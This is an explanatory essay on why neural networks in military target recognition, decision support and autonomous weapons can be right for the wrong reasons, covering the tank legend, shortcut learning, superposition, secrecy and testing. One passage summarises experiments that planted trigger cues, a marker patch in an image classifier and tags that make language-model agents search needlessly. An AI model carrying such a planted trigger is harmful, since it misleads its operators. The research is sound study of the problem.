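# Opaque neural networks in military AI and the risk of right answers for the wrong reasons

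## What it means to be right for the wrong reason

Neural networks are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use them to recognise vehicles in images, rank possible targets, summarise intelligence and guide weapons. A network can give a correct answer by relying on something that only happened to accompany the correct answer in its examples. It may then start giving wrong answers when circumstances change. Users usually have no warning, because the network gives them an answer without a readable reason.

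### The tank story

The usual illustration is a story about an army that wanted a network to find tanks half hidden among trees. In the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, researchers photographed a wood with and without tanks and trained a network to tell the two sets of pictures apart. It succeeded, even on photographs held out of training, but failed completely on new pictures taken later in the same wood. The original pictures with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them.

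The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, collects many versions of the story, which contradict one another on almost every detail. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The cue the network picks up is cloud, shadow, the time of day or, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told it in 2011, a difference in how two rolls of film came out when developed. No version leads back to a report of the experiment. *Detecting Tanks* (2015), a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, points out that the 1992 article already calls the story a "legend", and that Hubert Dreyfus repeated it in a book of the same year without that word. Kaufman also finds it suspicious that nobody from such a project ever came forward to say what really happened.

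The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that the story came from him, and Yudkowsky posted the email in an online discussion, *machine learning and unintended consequences*. Fredkin recalled that about fifty years earlier, a speaker at a meeting in Los Angeles had shown how a network could detect tanks in a picture of a field. After the talk, Fredkin said that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. Even if he remembered this correctly, he did not say that anybody had tested his suggestion.

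Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, and Kanal later recalled that the method did well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Branwen guesses that the talk Fredkin heard was theirs. If so, the suspicion may well have been wrong, because the group's processing removed overall brightness from the pictures.

Classifiers do make this mistake. Branwen's essay quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose team built a classifier for 54 classes of insect. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier scored surprisingly well, until a saliency map (a picture marking the parts of an image that most influenced the output) showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

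### Networks, training and test sets

An image reaches a network as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point. The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, adds up the products and passes on the result:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's and b are parameters, and f is a fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The next layer takes these outputs as its inputs. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, such as "tank" and "no tank".

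Developers set the parameters by training the network, starting with random values and a collection of photographs that people have labelled as containing a tank or not. The training software runs a batch of photographs through the network and measures how far the scores are from the labels. It then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value for each parameter would have reduced the error, shifts all the parameters a little in the helpful direction, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Any parameters that reproduce the labels will do, even if the network isn't responding to turrets or tracks, and in a large network nobody can tell from the parameters what it is responding to.

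A network might reproduce the labels by memorising the photographs. Developers guard against this by setting some examples aside before training and measuring accuracy, the share of correct answers, on this held-out test set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that this practice assumes the same process produced and sampled both sets. A random split ensures this. A high score, like the one the network in the tank story achieved, is therefore good evidence that a network will do well on more pictures of the same origin.

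### Four combinations of answer and reason

Here, a network's "reason" for an output means the features of the input that the output depended on. The term does not imply that the network reasons. For a tank detector, the tank's appearance is a right reason and sunlight is a wrong one. The detector's answer can be correct or incorrect whichever it relies on.

| | Output depends on the tank's shape | Output depends on sunlight |
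|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | A tank stands in a sunny wood, and the network reports it because of the turret and hull | The same tank in the same wood, which the network reports because the ground is bright |
| **Incorrect answer** | Netting hides most of a tank, and the network misses it | The sunny wood is empty, and the network reports a tank |

Anyone who checks the answers will find the mistakes in the bottom row. A miss caused by netting is even fairly useful, because developers can learn from it which examples to add and operators can learn when to be careful. The two cells in the top row look the same from outside, and an accuracy figure combines them.

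A network that relies on the wrong feature can score higher on a test than one that relies on the right feature. Suppose the held-out set has 100 photographs, 50 of tanks in sunshine and 50 of empty woods under cloud. A network that responds only to sunlight gets all 100 right, while one that responds to shape but misses ten tanks in thick foliage gets 90, so a buyer who chooses by accuracy will pick the network that detects sunlight.

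The accuracy of a network that relies entirely on one cue is the share of pictures in which the cue agrees with the label. That share is 100% in the held-out set. It drops to about 50% if half the new pictures contain tanks and the weather is unrelated to whether a tank is present. It drops to zero if every picture with a tank comes from a cloudy day and every picture without one comes from a sunny day. Testing on another ten thousand photographs from the original two days would measure the 100% more precisely, but it would not show that accuracy falls when the relationship between weather and tanks changes.

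As a demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore have used at least three features to tell them apart: shape, number of white pixels (moons are smaller) and location. It did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between object and location, which showed that it had been using location.

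An observer can tell which of two rules a system follows only from cases where the rules give different answers. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a paper on robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, uses such cases. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A and task B with visual cue B, so a robot that ignores its instructions and follows the cue still succeeds. The test then pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A, so the robot's choice of task shows whether it was following the instruction or the cue.

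### When conditions change, and when an enemy changes them

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the problem by dividing the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the system is in use. Applying this definition therefore requires some knowledge of the conditions in which the system will be used, as well as the training data.

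A network that is right for the wrong reason often fails when it is used in a new place. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

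Sometimes a cue of this sort is harmless. Dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, and one skin-cancer classifier reportedly came to treat rulers as a sign of malignancy. Branwen doubts that this would hurt the classifier in a clinic, since dermatologists are unlikely to stop measuring worrying lesions. This reasoning holds only if nobody gains from the cue's failure, and in war an opponent does. An opponent who finds out, even by luck, that vehicles go undetected under cloud can move them under cloud, and one who knows what the network responds to can put it on a decoy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) addresses the danger in general terms. It requires testing that gives confidence in a weapon's performance against "adaptive adversaries", and it lists decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the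 causes of failure.

Researchers disagree about how often to expect current networks to be right for the wrong reason. Branwen considers a literal repeat of the tank story very unlikely, because developers now routinely even out brightness, train on altered copies of each picture, and start from networks already trained on a million or more varied images. Branwen also cites a 2011 comparison in which the accuracy of an older type of car recogniser fell from 57% to 36% on pictures from a different collection, a serious loss that still left it far from useless. Geirhos and colleagues are less reassured by scale, because very large collections contain systematic biases too.

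Recent experiments support some of that caution. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) tested an image classifier whose training had linked a small marker patch to cars. Adding the patch to 9,000 pictures of other things changed the classifier's answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a classifier with clean training. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found a similar problem in language-model agents that can use tools such as a search engine. When a search-related tag had accompanied factual questions in training, adding it to a mathematics problem caused many more needless searches. A coding-related tag that had accompanied mathematics problems had almost no such effect on one set of factual questions and a small effect on another, so a misleading cue does not always cause the mistake. The experimenters planted the cues in both papers, so the results show that models can still learn to rely on a wrong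 cue, but not how often ordinary military data contain one strong enough to matter.

### The military systems and their operators

The operator is the soldier, analyst or officer who uses a system's output or supervises its action, not the developer who built it. Who the operator is and how much they see depend on the system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that critics of "military AI" wrongly treat very different systems as one thing, and that an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another.

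Target recognition is the closest to the tank story. Software classifies objects in images from satellites, drones or radar, for example by type of vehicle. The operator is typically an image analyst or a member of a drone crew, who can often look at the same image and disagree with the software's classification.

Decision-support systems combine many sources and inform a human decision about what to attack. The US military's Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir, brings together drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports for analysts and commanders. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines used it in a single month, and that defence officials say it helped identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Some systems also rank people. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel's Lavender scores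 individuals on signs such as phone contacts and frequent changes of address. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Its operators are the analyst who reviews a nomination and the commander who approves it, and neither can check a risk score by looking at a photograph.

Language models are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage, which lets them answer questions, translate and summarise. Their operator may be a staff officer reading a briefing or an analyst reading a translation. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional strike based on technology that militaries already use. In it, an analyst reads a machine translation of an intercepted text message containing the words "launching soon". The analyst has little way to check the translation, because they do not speak the dialect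 of the original and the duty translator is unavailable. The phrase sets off an emergency procedure.

The Pentagon directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects and engages targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can step in and stop an engagement. These definitions date from 2023, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order to update the directive.

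The boundaries between levels of weapon autonomy are unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though the manufacturer's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. By contrast, Russia's V2U can find and strike targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

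NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon statement that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". The operator of an autonomous weapon may have switched it on an hour earlier and never seen the image it acted on. Any judgement about what the weapon's recognition software depends on therefore has to come before launch.

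## Why billions of connections do not give a readable reason

A trained network is a file of parameters, and anyone who has the file can read every number in it. They still won't learn from those numbers why the network reported a tank. A system is opaque when people know its inputs and outputs but not why one led to the other, so a network can be opaque even to someone who has full access to it.

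### One picture through a small network

A network with eleven parameters is enough to show the difficulty. Its input is a picture of three points, with brightnesses of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Two units, A and B, each take a weighted sum of all three numbers plus a constant, and a fixed nonlinear function turns negative results into zero. A last unit takes a weighted sum of A and B, which is the score for "tank":

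A = 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.67

B = −0.6 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = −0.16, which becomes 0

score = 1.2 × 0.67 − 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 = 0.904

Another fixed function squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the network reports a tank with a confidence of 0.71.

Those three lines are nearly the whole calculation, but there is no general answer to whether a bright third point is evidence for a tank. In the first picture, brightening that point from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score from 0.904 to 0.94. In a second picture, with brightnesses of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7, brightening it by the same amount lowers the score from 0.424 to 0.404. The parameters are the same, but unit B produces zero for the first picture, so its weights have no effect, whereas in the second it is active and counts against "tank".

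The nonlinear function causes this, but designers cannot simply leave it out. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a study for the US Department of Defense by the scientific advisory group JASON, explains that without that function, any number of layers collapses into a single weighted sum. Each point would then have one fixed weight that a person could read off, but the network could only separate classes that a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate. It could not, for example, tell apart two interleaved spirals, whereas a network with four nonlinear layers between input and output can.

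Networks in use repeat the same steps on a much larger scale. JASON described networks with tens or hundreds of layers, each containing thousands to millions of units, and often billions of parameters in total. A language model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards, but reading one parameter a second without stopping would take about 222 years. The reader would still have the same problem as with the eleven parameters, because the effect of each one depends on the others and on the input.

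### Concepts that share units

An analyst could examine activations, the numbers that the units produce for a particular picture, instead of the parameters. If one unit responded only to turrets and another only to sunlight, seeing which was active would give the analyst at least part of the reason for the network's answer. Some units in image networks do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that responds to city names, date formats, pieces of program code and proper names. A single concept also usually affects many units.

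One explanation is superposition, which researchers had already suggested and Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate. A network can store more concepts than it has units if each concept has its own pattern of activity across several units rather than its own unit. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm as long as only a few of the concepts are present at once.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with three colours stored in two units. The same numbers could stand for a turret, foliage and sunlight:

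| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Turret | 1 | 0 |
| Foliage | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Sunlight | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Turret and foliage | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Turret and sunlight | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Foliage and sunlight | −1 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

On a graph, the patterns for the three single concepts form the corners of an equilateral triangle, which puts them as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. An analyst who sees −0.5 on unit 1 cannot tell whether the picture contains foliage or sunlight without also reading unit 2.

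Even both units together do not always show what a picture contains. A picture with all three concepts gives the same reading as a picture with none. If concepts can be present to different degrees, a turret at one-third strength gives (0.33, 0), and so does a turret at full strength with foliage and sunlight each at two-thirds. The two units' readings identify the contents with certainty only if at most two of the three concepts are present.

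The next layer of the network can separate the concepts as long as few are present at once. For each concept, it multiplies the two readings by that concept's pattern, adds the products and turns negative sums into zero. If the picture contains only a turret, the sum is 1 for the turret and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, which becomes zero. Packing three concepts into two units therefore causes few errors if the concepts seldom occur together. However, a person who watches either unit alone can be misled even when only one concept is present.

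To see whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. In one experiment, a network compressed five features of differing importance into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were often present together, but stored more of them in overlapping patterns when they were rarely present. Five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Storing another feature reduces reconstruction error, and although overlap increases it, features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

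Researchers differ on how much superposition explains about large networks. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from their toy models. Ivanitskiy and colleagues consider the evidence from real networks ample, and mention that the stored representation of the word "tie" mixes patterns related to clothing and to competition results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, still lists superposition as a hypothesis. The practical difficulty remains whoever is right, because researchers have observed units that respond to several unrelated things, and superposition is a proposed explanation for them.

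Some tools can partly decode these patterns, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes their use on a commercial language model. But finding a concept inside a network does not establish the reason for an output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about a feature on a scale from its presence in the network to an explanation of the network's computation. If an engineer found a pattern for sunlight in a tank detector, this would show that the detector registers sunlight, but its answer might still depend on the turret.

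Overlap also affects the connections. In the triangle, a turret at full strength lowers the reading for foliage by 0.5. An inspector could conclude that the network had learned that turrets and foliage rarely go together, when the number is only a side effect of storing both in the same two units. In an informal note that they call very preliminary, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied this kind of interference by training two small networks on the same task from different random starts. The useful connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference in one was unrelated to that in the other. In a more realistic version, useful connections and interference overlapped in size, so an inspector could not simply ignore the small numbers. If large networks are similar, an inspector who reads every parameter will also read a lot of noise.

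### Size is only part of the cause

In its report, JASON attributed the opacity of neural networks mainly to their size. It distinguished a network's program code, which engineers can write and check by ordinary standards, from the millions or billions of parameters set during training. JASON concluded that this "un-transparent mass of coefficients" makes it impossible to understand exactly how the network works, so no one can know how it will respond to every possible input.

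JASON described a network that correctly classified a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculated which change to the picture would move the network's classification most directly towards "gibbon", and applied it very faintly. People still saw a panda, but the network classified the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

A network's answer to any single input can be calculated, so "unknowable" is right only about all possible inputs taken together. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, compares the hope of understanding a network by sorting through its contents with an idea of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined a being that could calculate the future because it knew the position and motion of every particle. Hawkins points out that later physics undid Laplace's theory. For an image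 classifier, however, somebody with the parameter file is almost in that being's position, because they can calculate the answer to any picture. But a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 points consists of 3 million numbers, so they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures. They still lack a short general description, such as "it responds to the turret", that would also hold for pictures nobody has tried.

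Such a description is harder to find for a large network, but a small network can lack one too. The eleven-parameter network has no simple rule for its third point, and small networks that classify vehicles in radar images have turned out to rely on the ground around the vehicle.

A readable rule also doesn't show whether a network is right for the right reason. A detector could have a single unit that adds up the brightness of every point in an image and reports a tank if the total is high enough, a rule anyone can understand. In daylight photographs like those in the tank story, it responds to the weather. In thermal images taken on a cold night, where a vehicle with a running engine shows up bright against the ground, the same unit with the same parameters responds to the vehicle's heat. The parameters describe how the detector combines numbers. To find out what those numbers correspond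 to in the world, somebody has to look at the images and know how they were collected.

Size alone doesn't make software this opaque. In the older approach to automatic target recognition, engineers built a real or virtual model of each target, measured it and coded the data into the program by hand, as JASON recounts. Such a program can be very long, but the engineer who wrote each part can usually explain its purpose. With machine learning, the training procedure finds the boundaries between targets and other objects. This helps an armed force that keeps meeting new vehicles, because it can retrain the system instead of writing new code. But nobody wrote the resulting rule, so there is no author who can explain it.

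Fitting a curve to measured points shows on a small scale how training differs from programming. Stadelmann, in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, takes eleven slightly inaccurate measurements of the parabola y = x². A programmer who knows the formula can write a program that is right everywhere. Training instead adjusts the parameters of a flexible curve until it passes close to the eleven points. The curve nearly matches the parabola where the points are dense, but it can stray far from it in a gap between them. Training rewards closeness to the points, whether or not anybody could recognise the parabola from the parameters. Similarly, as Barez and colleagues put it, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

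Training could also have produced many other sets of parameters. JASON noted that networks trained for the same job on different data, or on the same data in a different order, end up with different parameters and will probably give different results in unusual cases. It also found that most models need retraining from time to time. What an engineer has learned about how one version works internally may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

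JASON's briefings were unclassified, came largely from universities, and covered none of the Pentagon's own development programmes. Its conclusions are therefore about the technology of 2016 and cannot show how well any particular military system performed. Its explanation of why the parameters are hard to understand still applies, because training still sets them and today's networks are much larger.

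### Secrecy, lack of training and the network itself

Many people who depend on a network would not understand it even if a perfect explanation existed, because they would never see the explanation or could not follow it. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity. Companies and governments keep systems secret, most people lack the technical training to understand them, and trained systems calculate in ways that do not match how people reason. The third source remains even for an expert with full access.

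These sources affect people differently depending on their job. A typical division looks like this:

| | Secrecy | Lack of technical training | The network itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soldier** | Rarely sees the training data or test reports | Usually has no machine-learning training, and little time to use it | Receives a label and a confidence figure without a reason |
| **Staff officer** | May have a security clearance but no access to the contractor's data | Knows operations better than machine learning | Cannot give the commander the network's reason for a recommendation |
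| **Test engineer** | Depends on what the contractor hands over | Has the training | Can measure what the network does but cannot read the cause from its parameters |
| **Developer** | Has the parameters, but may lack classified data from operations | Has the training | Has the same difficulty as the test engineer |

The developer's row shows most clearly that the network itself is a separate source of opacity. Disclosure and education don't remove it, since even the people who built a network generally can't say why it gave a particular answer. An army can reduce the other two kinds of opacity by releasing documents and running courses, and both are worth doing. For instance, a soldier who knows that a detector was trained only on pictures from one desert has good reason to be cautious about using it in a forest, even without understanding its parameters.

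An article by Nicholas Carroll in The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence publication, describes a soldier whose targeting system marks a building as containing enemy fighters, with high confidence. The system may have picked up a pattern of foot traffic or an infrared signature associated with hostile forces, but the soldier doesn't know what it detected. To judge the building, the soldier would need to know the cue, because foot traffic could come from fighters or from a family with many visitors.

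A staff officer has to justify a recommendation to somebody else. Hawkins quotes a soldier who expected to get "punched in the face" for bringing a commander a course of action and saying the computer had recommended it. A security clearance would not help this soldier much, because the missing justification isn't in a classified document.

For test engineers, secrecy often starts with the supplier. The law professor Ashley Deeks warns that companies may resist sharing data or algorithms with the government, or give a careless or untruthful account of the training data (quoted in Patel, 2025, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book). Such secrecy makes wrong reasons much harder to find. An engineer who has the training pictures can notice that all the tanks stand in sunshine, but one who has only the finished network has to guess that sunshine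 might matter and then test for it.

State secrecy adds to this opacity. In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) observes that national security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and generally the least visible to the public. AI systems that are themselves hard to understand now inform some of these decisions. Deeks calls this combination of an opaque system inside a secretive institution a double black box.

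The institutions that normally check the executive then have trouble doing so. Government lawyers have to judge whether an operation is lawful, but will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially one that a contractor trained. Members of Congress may not know why a weapon failed, how autonomous it was or whether AI helped to write an intelligence report, so they may not even know which incidents to investigate.

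Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk national security AI and require the executive to report on it to Congress, much as it already does for covert action. Patel thinks this would be an improvement, but asks whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate the reports. The objection is fair, because disclosure doesn't help readers who lack the technical training to use it. Expertise alone wouldn't make the parameters readable either.

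Deeks expects the court that authorises foreign-intelligence surveillance to ask for an AI system's training data, parameters and error rates, while Patel doubts that it would do so unless Congress required it. The parameters would probably help the judges least. They are a list of several billion numbers, and disclosing them would satisfy a demand for openness without showing what the system relies on. Training data can reveal a misleading cue such as sunshine, and error rates are informative if they come from varied conditions.

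In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, objects that the common assurance of a "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of that person's involvement. An officer who approves a recommendation without any means of judging it is still in the loop, but the officer's presence does not make the network any less opaque.

Secrecy also removes some of the best chances to discover a wrong reason. Edward Fredkin said that just looking at the pictures made him suspect the tank detector relied on brightness. In a classified programme, far fewer people see the pictures, and some of those people will have chosen them.

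## How training makes a network rely on the wrong cue

A label records that a photograph contains a tank, but not which part of the photograph makes the label correct, so training strengthens any cue that helps to reproduce it. Suppose a detector with a single unit receives two measured cues, the brightness of the sky and the length of anything shaped like a gun barrel. After each picture, the training software changes the weight of each cue:

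change in weight = step size × (label − confidence) × cue

The label is 1 for a tank and 0 for no tank. Suppose the detector gives a confidence of 0.71 to a picture of a tank in which the sky cue is 0.9 and the barrel cue is 0.2. Training changes each cue's weight by the step size times the error times the cue's value. With a step size of 0.1 and an error of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29, the sky's weight rises by 0.026 and the barrel's by 0.006. This formula doesn't include whether a cue has anything to do with tanks. The sky's weight rises more because the sky cue has a larger value, and it will keep rising if skies are usually bright in pictures with tanks and dark in the others.

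A shortcut is a cue that predicts the correct answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues grouped problems that researchers had studied separately, including the tank legend, under the name "shortcut learning". Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling colours apart, which surprised the experimenters because rats see colour poorly.

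### Two cues that disagree

In an invented example, an army wants to tell tanks from trucks and has equal numbers of photographs of each. It took most of the tank pictures on a sandy range and most of the truck pictures in a paved depot. The vehicle's outline, often blurred by distance or foliage, indicates the correct class in 80% of pictures, and the background does so in 95%. Within each class, the two cues are independent, so a misleading outline is as common on sand as on paving.

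A tank-like outline is four times as common among tanks as among trucks (80% against 20%), and sand is 19 times as common (95% against 5%). When cues are independent, these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add up:

weight of the vehicle cue = ln(0.80 / 0.20) = ln 4 = 1.39

weight of the background cue = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

The classifier adds a cue's weight to the score if the cue points to "tank" and subtracts it if the cue points to "truck". It reports a tank if the total is above zero. Given enough pictures, ordinary training arrives at a weight of 1.39 for the outline and 2.94 for the background. If the outline points to a tank and the background to a truck, the total is 1.39 − 2.94 = −1.55, and the classifier reports a truck. Whenever the two cues disagree, the classifier follows the background, because the background has the larger weight.

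The table gives the share of each kind of picture in the army's own collection, in a place where the background is unrelated to the type of vehicle, and in a place where the association is reversed, with tanks mostly on paving and trucks mostly on sand.

| | Classifier's answer | Army's collection | Background uninformative | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues correct | Correct | 76% | 40% | 4% |
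| Only the background correct | Correct | 19% | 10% | 1% |
| Only the vehicle cue correct | Wrong | 4% | 40% | 76% |
| Both cues wrong | Wrong | 1% | 10% | 19% |
| **Classifier's accuracy** | | **95%** | **50%** | **5%** |
| **Accuracy of the vehicle cue alone** | | **80%** | **80%** | **80%** |

Training has produced a classifier that scores 95% on the army's collection, the highest score possible for any rule that uses these two cues. The vehicle cue never changes the classifier's answer, only its confidence, which is 99% when the cues agree and 83% when they disagree. These figures are accurate for the army's collection but misleading elsewhere. Where the association is reversed, the cues agree in 23% of pictures, and the classifier still has 99% confidence in those answers but is right in only about one in six.

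Taking more photographs at the same range and depot would not help, because the background would still give the wrong answer in one picture in twenty, whether the army had a thousand pictures or a million. Better information about the vehicle could help. If three vehicle cues were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would outweigh the background when they all agreed (log-odds of 4.16 against 2.94), but two such cues would not (2.77).

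### Cues from the way people collect pictures

"Bias" has three different meanings in discussions of such failures. Dataset bias is a pattern that comes from how the data were collected, like the sand under the tanks. The implicit bias of training is a learning procedure's unprogrammed tendency to favor some of the many solutions that fit the data. Demographic bias is a systematic and unfair inclination for or against groups of people.

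Even a carefully collected dataset can be biased. Most photographs of cows show grass because cows usually stand on it. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

A network may also rely on cues that people generally can't see. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, studied one such kind, the traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in a picture. Photographers choose their equipment to suit the subject, so certain traces tend to appear with certain subjects. In a large collection of web images, for instance, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. An army that photographed its own vehicles from a few metres away and the enemy's through a long lens would create the same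 kind of difference.

To measure the effect, Stojnić and colleagues used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They assigned each kind one of 22 settings of JPEG, a file format that saves space by discarding fine detail. They saved a chosen share of the training pictures with the setting assigned to their kind and the rest with a random one. Recognising a kind's setting narrows the possibilities from 1,000 to about 45. As the share grew, networks scored higher on test pictures processed in the same way. Accuracy on the original test pictures held up while the share was small but fell once it was large. The networks also became more sensitive to traces that the researchers had not manipulated, such as those left by resizing or by the make of camera.

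Large, varied image collections also have recognisable marks. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that a network could tell which of three large collections a new picture came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) mentions similar tests on emotion recognition, licence plates and 15 public collections of brain scans. When training data combines collections, such as pictures from two army exercises, and one contains more tanks than another, a network that can recognise the collection can use it as a cue for tanks.

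### Why the held-out test repeats the cue

If 95% of the army's pictures have the expected background, so will about 95% of a randomly chosen test set. This makes shortcut learning different from overfitting, in which a network fits peculiarities of individual training pictures that don't recur even in other pictures from the same source. Three rules that the army's network might learn show the difference:

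| Rule | Training pictures | Held-out pictures from the same places | New place, background uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise each picture and guess on new ones | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the background | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the vehicle's outline | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The held-out test shows that the first rule fails, but it ranks the background above the outline. Only testing on pictures from somewhere else ranks the outline above the background.

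A high score on a general test of image recognition is little evidence that a model avoids shortcuts either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public models that match images with text. One of its tests, UrbanCars, asks whether a vehicle is a city type, such as a compact car, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each picture shows the vehicle against a city or country background, with an object such as a traffic light or a cow beside it. A model's score is its accuracy on the combination of vehicle, background and object that it handled worst. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet, a general test, scored 31%, 74% and 86% on UrbanCars. Nobody had trained the models on these pictures, so they must have acquired their associations between vehicles and surroundings from the web images and captions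 they were originally trained on.

The number of parameters correlated well with accuracy on ImageNet (0.68, where 1 means identical rankings) but hardly at all with the worst-case score on UrbanCars (0.05). The training data mattered more. In one case, models trained on filtered data averaged 79% on the worst combination, compared with 54% for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data. The largest model tested had 3.6 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models now in use.

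### The implicit bias of training

In the tank and truck example, the background was the better predictor, so any competent learning procedure would have used it. Often, though, the object alone is enough to identify it, as in a clear photograph of a tank on sand. A network could then reach zero error using only the vehicle, so if it still relies on the sand, the data can't be the whole explanation.

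The network's final parameter setting, out of the many possible, then depends on the training procedure. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a simple case. It examined gradient descent, which reduces the error in repeated small steps, on a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary between two classes. The data could be separated without mistakes by such a boundary, and usually many boundaries can do this. Gradient descent gradually turns the boundary towards the one with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example, although nobody has asked for a large margin.

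It does so because the usual measure of error shrinks exponentially as an example moves away from the boundary on the correct side. An example with a score of 2 contributes about e⁻² = 0.135 to the error, and one with a score of 5 contributes about e⁻⁵ = 0.007, a ratio of 20 to 1. Once further training has doubled all the weights, the scores are 4 and 10 and the ratio is about 400 to 1. By then the examples nearest the boundary determine almost every change. The process is very slow, and the boundary can keep turning long after the classifier has stopped making mistakes on the training data. Soudry and colleagues add that a different training method, such as the widely used Adam, has a different implicit bias.

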